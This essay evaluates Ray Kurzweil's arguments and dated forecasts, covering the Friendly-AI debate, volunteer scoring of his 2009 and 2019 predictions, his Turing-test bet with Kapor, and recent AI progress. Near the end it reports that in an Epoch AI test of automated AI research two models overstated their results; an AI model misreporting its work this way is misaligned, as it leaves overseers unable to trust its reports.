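Kurzweil's case against relinquishment deserved a better answer. His reasons are strong against abandoning a whole field such as genetics or robotics, where the benefits are large and the same knowledge serves many purposes, but weaker against narrow bans. Many democracies, for example, ban the cloning of human babies and haven't become totalitarian. Even a ban that some people evade can slow a technology down, which may be worth doing if the time is used to make it safer. The difficulty is still getting rivals to hold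 back together, which Rubin passed over in 2006.

On AI safety, Kurzweil said that the best way to make sure future AIs have the values we want is to have those values ourselves now, and that people outside engineering should join the discussion. He seems right that a society with bad values is unlikely to build good machines. But good values don't pass automatically from people to the things they make, and Schulman doesn't report how Kurzweil thought AIs would acquire them.

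Keiper and Schulman took up the problem in 2011 in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, answering the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than Kurzweil. Yudkowsky wanted to build machines that would willingly do what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of anyone's personal environment. Keiper and Schulman replied that philosophers have argued about ethics for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a system that anyone could program into a machine. In one of their examples, a child asks a robot babysitter for ice cream. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't forbid giving it to him, but the robot would have to consider his diet, whether he has had dinner, and how sad he is. In a harder case, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another, and somebody will get hurt whether or not it acts. More computing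 power would help the robot predict the outcomes, but people would still disagree about how to value them. Keiper and Schulman also argued that a machine without longings like ours couldn't understand ours, and so couldn't be our friend. Schulman later wrote in a New Atlantis post for *Futurisms* readers that a sentient and autonomous being guaranteed to act friendly is "a technical impossibility".

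This is a good argument that AI can't be guaranteed safe, but a less convincing one that it can't be safe enough. Parents hire babysitters who have decent judgment, even though no one has solved ethics, and a machine might have that judgment too. A very powerful machine would need to be far more reliable than a babysitter, though, because its mistakes could be much harder to undo. Kurzweil's advice also leaves open whose values the machines should have when people disagree.

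### The Rapture and the forecast

Schulman was struck by how the audience treated Kurzweil. The master of ceremonies told them that Kurzweil was the reason they were all there, and a few people tried to start a standing ovation. Kurzweil ran twenty minutes over, the only speaker that day to exceed his time. It reminded Schulman of a king descending after the play to give his judgment. He thought people listened raptly, but not because they especially wanted to know what Kurzweil had to say.

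Schulman's closing retrospective, which another blog quoted at length in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), described an atmosphere of "celebrity worship". During the breaks, people asked one another whether they had seen Ray. Many had known the movement only through the internet and were excited just to meet others who shared their beliefs. Schulman argued that the organizers had copied the format of a scientific conference for a movement with goals, not a science. He wanted more discussion and heard many attendees complain that they hadn't been able to ask questions.

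Under Schulman's summary of the first day for The New Atlantis, a commenter named Alan wrote that proponents of the Singularity talk about it exactly as certain Christians talk about the Rapture, when they expect God to take believers up into immortal life. Schulman told Alan he was "quite right" and mentioned that the novelist Ken MacLeod had called the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". But he added that transhumanists want to bring about their Rapture "by their own hands, not by God's".

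Schulman meant this partly as a criticism, since he went on to speak of the triumph of the technological will. But the distinction also helps Kurzweil. If people have to build the Singularity, they can fail, and anyone can check their progress using price-performance curves, a kind of evidence that believers in the Rapture can't offer skeptics.

Kurzweil had answered the comparison to religion in *The Singularity Is Near*. He granted that his expectations at least appear similar to those of traditional religions, but said he hadn't been looking for a substitute for faith. He began studying technological trends to time his own inventions, and his theory grew out of that. He also joked about the comparison. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, points out that the book includes a picture of Kurzweil as a street prophet of the End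 Times. Hughes, a transhumanist, sees Singularitarians as heirs to religious movements that expected a perfect world to arrive soon. He says most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison and insist that they rely only on scientific extrapolation.

Even if the comparison is accurate, it wouldn't make the forecast false, because a comforting belief can be true, and the hopes of Kurzweil's audience don't affect how fast computers get cheaper. But it could be a reason to trust his judgment less where the data leave him room to choose. An audience that reveres a speaker and has little chance to question him is also unlikely to catch his mistakes.

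A more specific version of the charge concerns the predicted dates. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed people who had publicly predicted mind uploading and compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people tend to place a hopeful prediction at the latest date that still lets them live to see it. The law is named after Maes and Joel Garreau, the reporter who wrote about the Curve.

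The evidence for the law is anecdotal, and a larger study did not support it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, examined 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. Many of the dates fell well before the forecaster's expected death, and many others well after it. This is much better evidence than a list of colleagues, but it doesn't quite settle Maes's original claim, because she was looking at people who expected uploading to save them from death, and someone can predict AI without hoping for that.

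Kurzweil's own dates don't fit her pattern well. He was born in 1948, turned 70 in 2018, and will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He hopes that medicine will keep him alive long enough, and one could stretch the law to cover that lifespan, but it would then fit almost any date chosen by someone who expects to live a very long time. Wishful thinking could most easily have affected his judgment of how much computing power is enough. Yet if he had wanted to be sure of seeing the Singularity, he could have dated it to the early 2030s, when he expected each year's new machines to match the computing power of all human brains combined.

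## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil made his most detailed predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, and several people have compared his predictions with what happened. Their estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 94%.

### Who scored the predictions, and how

Kurzweil has scored his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that looked wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Those two groups make up 94% of the total. That October he published his reasoning for every prediction in *How My Predictions Are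 Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). He now counted 147 predictions and marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. People who credit him with 86% are counting both the correct and the essentially correct predictions.

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the study that tested the Maes–Garreau law, first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He found five more or less true and four more or less false, and couldn't classify the other. He wanted other people to do the grading, so he split the claims about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to assess them. He published their results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013).

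Nine volunteers marked the statements in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One marked all 172, and the others marked at least ten each. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, so anything that had come true by the end of 2011 counted. Of the 531 marks, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false", 32% "false" and 11% undecided. A separate group on the website Youtopia marked Kurzweil more harshly, but its results are less reliable because nobody randomized the order.

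In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom marked everything. Kurzweil did much worse. Of the 3,078 marks, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false", with 10% undecided. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false and all of which concerned virtual reality and communication at a distance. For example, Kurzweil had expected that phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected through eyewear, and that people would often prefer virtual sex even with a partner nearby. The statement that the human underclass would still be an issue got the best average mark.

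| Scoring | Year predicted | Predictions | Right or nearly | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil's second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

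The last three rows give shares of marks, not of predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu (2022), in *futurist predictions*, objects that such totals can't show how many predictions came true, because volunteers could skip any prediction. When Luu averaged the marks for each prediction for 2019, 3 of the 105 came out as true and 32 as false.

When marks are averaged, a few dissenting ones pull a prediction away from "true" or "false", yet ten times as many predictions stayed at "false" as at "true". Skipped statements also matter less for the 2019 predictions than for the 2009 ones, where most volunteers marked only some of the statements. Armstrong found that leaving out the four people who skipped around made no real difference to the 2019 totals.

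Luu also scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% of them accurate. This was a much stricter test, in which near misses counted as wrong. The best of the professional futurists Luu could score, Patrick Dixon, got 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. The programmer Steve Yegge, who was predicting developments in his own industry, got 50%, so a much higher score was possible.

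Luu says Kurzweil scored low because he "rounds up", choosing whichever figures make growth look fastest. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029. He has not changed his date for human-level AI, however, which has been 2029 since 1999.

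### Vague wording and late credit

Much of the gap between 86% and 42% seems to come from how people read the predictions rather than from disagreement about the facts. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 cables would be "disappearing", and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct, pointing out that he hadn't said the cables would already be gone. Armstrong looked around an office full of cables and marked it weakly true. A strict grader could call it false, because Kurzweil included displays, nearly all of which still had cables.

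The two men disagreed more about dictation. Kurzweil had predicted that people would create most text by speaking to a computer, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He conceded that dictation did not account for most text, but marked the prediction partially correct because a popular dictation app came out in December 2009. Armstrong marked it false because people still typed and the software made more mistakes than human transcribers.

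Kurzweil also predicted that cars would drive themselves on "intelligent roads", mainly on long trips, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. He marked this wrong, "about ten years off". But Armstrong had split it into two statements, and one volunteer reported marking the first false and the second true. This gave Kurzweil half the credit for a failed prediction because local roads were still mostly conventional. Splitting predictions can inflate anyone's score, and Kurzweil's own list has similar items, such as his prediction that a satisfactory virtual sense of touch would not yet exist, for which he gave himself full marks.

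Kurzweil graded himself most generously on household computers. He had predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred, most of them built into appliances. He cited an estimate of about 30 per home and added roughly three dozen for a car, for a total of about 66. He then said that many homes came close to 100 and marked the prediction essentially correct. His evidence that people commonly wore computers in their clothing included a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets and a better example, a running shoe with a processor in the sole.

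John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, criticized Kurzweil's predictions more generally in IEEE Spectrum. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it was already happening, because the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had come out in 2002. Rennie also questioned how original Kurzweil's successes were. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that people would use computer networks in daily life, but by 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

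Kurzweil's main defense was that his critics picked out the failures. That was a fair reply to Anissimov, since seven misses out of 108 predictions would be an excellent record. But it doesn't answer Armstrong, who started with ten randomly chosen predictions and then had volunteers grade the whole set.

Kurzweil has also argued that he deserves credit for predictions that come true late. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would then win their bet, but the future would still look like the one Kurzweil predicted, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries, if a machine ever passes at all. This is a good answer to someone who says that human-level AI is impossible, but a weaker defense of dated forecasts, since timing was his reason for studying trends. Rennie noted that anyone who had relied on Kurzweil's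 dates to start a business around self-driving cars or live translation could have been in trouble.

Credit for predictions that come true late also needs limits, because almost any prediction of better technology will come true eventually. One of Kurzweil's three admitted failures was a joking prediction that Microsoft would be worth a trillion dollars, and the company has since passed that value. Self-driving cars have arrived, but they rely on their own sensors, so his prediction about intelligent roads still has not come true.

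Armstrong thought 42% was a good score, because many of the predictions were specific and ten years is a long time in computing. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for 2009, but nobody has a proper baseline for comparison. Some of the predictions were close to obvious in 1999, and it is hard to tell in hindsight which ones. Many also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would. The volunteers may also have been unaware of some of the latest products, which would have lowered Kurzweil's score.

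A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did better on software. He expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon by 2019, and they haven't. But he expected neural networks to be in wide use, which few people would have believed in 1999, and by 2019 they were.

### The 2029 forecast and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is mainly about software, where his record is better. When Rennie wrote in 2010, many neuroscientists and AI researchers thought that nobody had more than a faint idea how to build it and that the date was highly unrealistic.

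In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They put up $20,000, which will go, with interest, to a foundation of the winner's choice. The rules on the Long Bets website call for three judges and four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge interviews each candidate in writing for two hours. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as good as those of two of the people.

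Researchers have already run easier versions of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was which. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time. The judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the person 23% of the time.

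This doesn't settle the bet, because a judge with two hours can look for contradictions, return to earlier answers and set problems that expose a machine. But GPT-4.5 is now an old model and its successors are much more capable, so Kurzweil seems more likely than not to win. Oddly, a current model would have to answer more slowly and show less knowledge than it could, so passing requires skill at impersonation, which has little to do with intelligence.

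AI's abilities in mathematics and software are more impressive than passing for a person. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which calculations are hard even to approximate, along with a computer-checkable version. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

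These are tasks that very few people could do, or could do so quickly. Human-level AI in Kurzweil's sense requires more, and the abilities of current models are still uneven. But his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up far better than most of his predictions for 2019. If he were ten years early on this as well, human-level AI would arrive in 2039, and if everything took twice as long as he expected in 1999, it would arrive in 2059. Both dates now look too late. 2029 is a reasonable forecast, and if it is wrong, it will probably be off by years rather than decades.

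Schulman has also become less doubtful about the technology since 2009. In *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (2023), an essay for The New Atlantis, he recalled that people who knew the field had long considered "artificial intelligence" something of a scam, and argued that the latest systems might be different. His larger disagreement with Kurzweil was always over the view that a person is a pattern, which he can still reject while conceding that the machines have become impressive.

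### Whether the mechanism was right

Kurzweil's hardware dates could be right for the wrong reasons. They depended on how much computing $1,000 would buy and on feedback between computers and the engineers who design them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the recent growth in what models can do has come mainly from better algorithms, meaning methods of training or running a model that get more from the same computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. By Kurzweil's latest figures, a dollar buys only about 1.7 times as much computing each year. A forecast based on price-performance alone therefore leaves out most of what has driven progress.

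Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. This gives Kurzweil a partial reply, since if cheaper computing leads to better algorithms, then algorithmic progress is partly a result of his trend and not a rival to it. But the price curve doesn't show how many good ideas a given amount of computing will produce, so it can't be used to predict when they will come.

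The power of a $1,000 computer was also the wrong measure to track. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total to train. A machine running at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 figure for reproducing the brain's functions, would need about 317 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Companies train models in far less time by buying enormous numbers of chips. Kurzweil's equations include a term for growing investment, but he left it out when he asked what a fixed sum would buy.

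The evidence for acceleration is better than it was when he wrote. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the research group METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard formulas relating loss to computing power and data would have suggested a slowdown.

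Kurzweil's feedback loops should produce this kind of speed-up, although he expected it in the price of computing, where the doubling time has lengthened instead. The speed-up doesn't prove that feedback is the cause, because the data come from one company and cover less than a year of faster progress, and a few unusually good ideas could have had the same effect.

If AI systems are causing the acceleration, they should be able to do AI research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

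This result is consistent with Kurzweil's original loop, because that loop only requires people to work faster with better computers, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. The result is evidence against a stronger loop, in which machines make the discoveries and human researchers no longer determine the speed of progress. His prediction for 2029 doesn't depend on the stronger loop, but that loop would make the much larger changes he expects by 2045 easier to believe.
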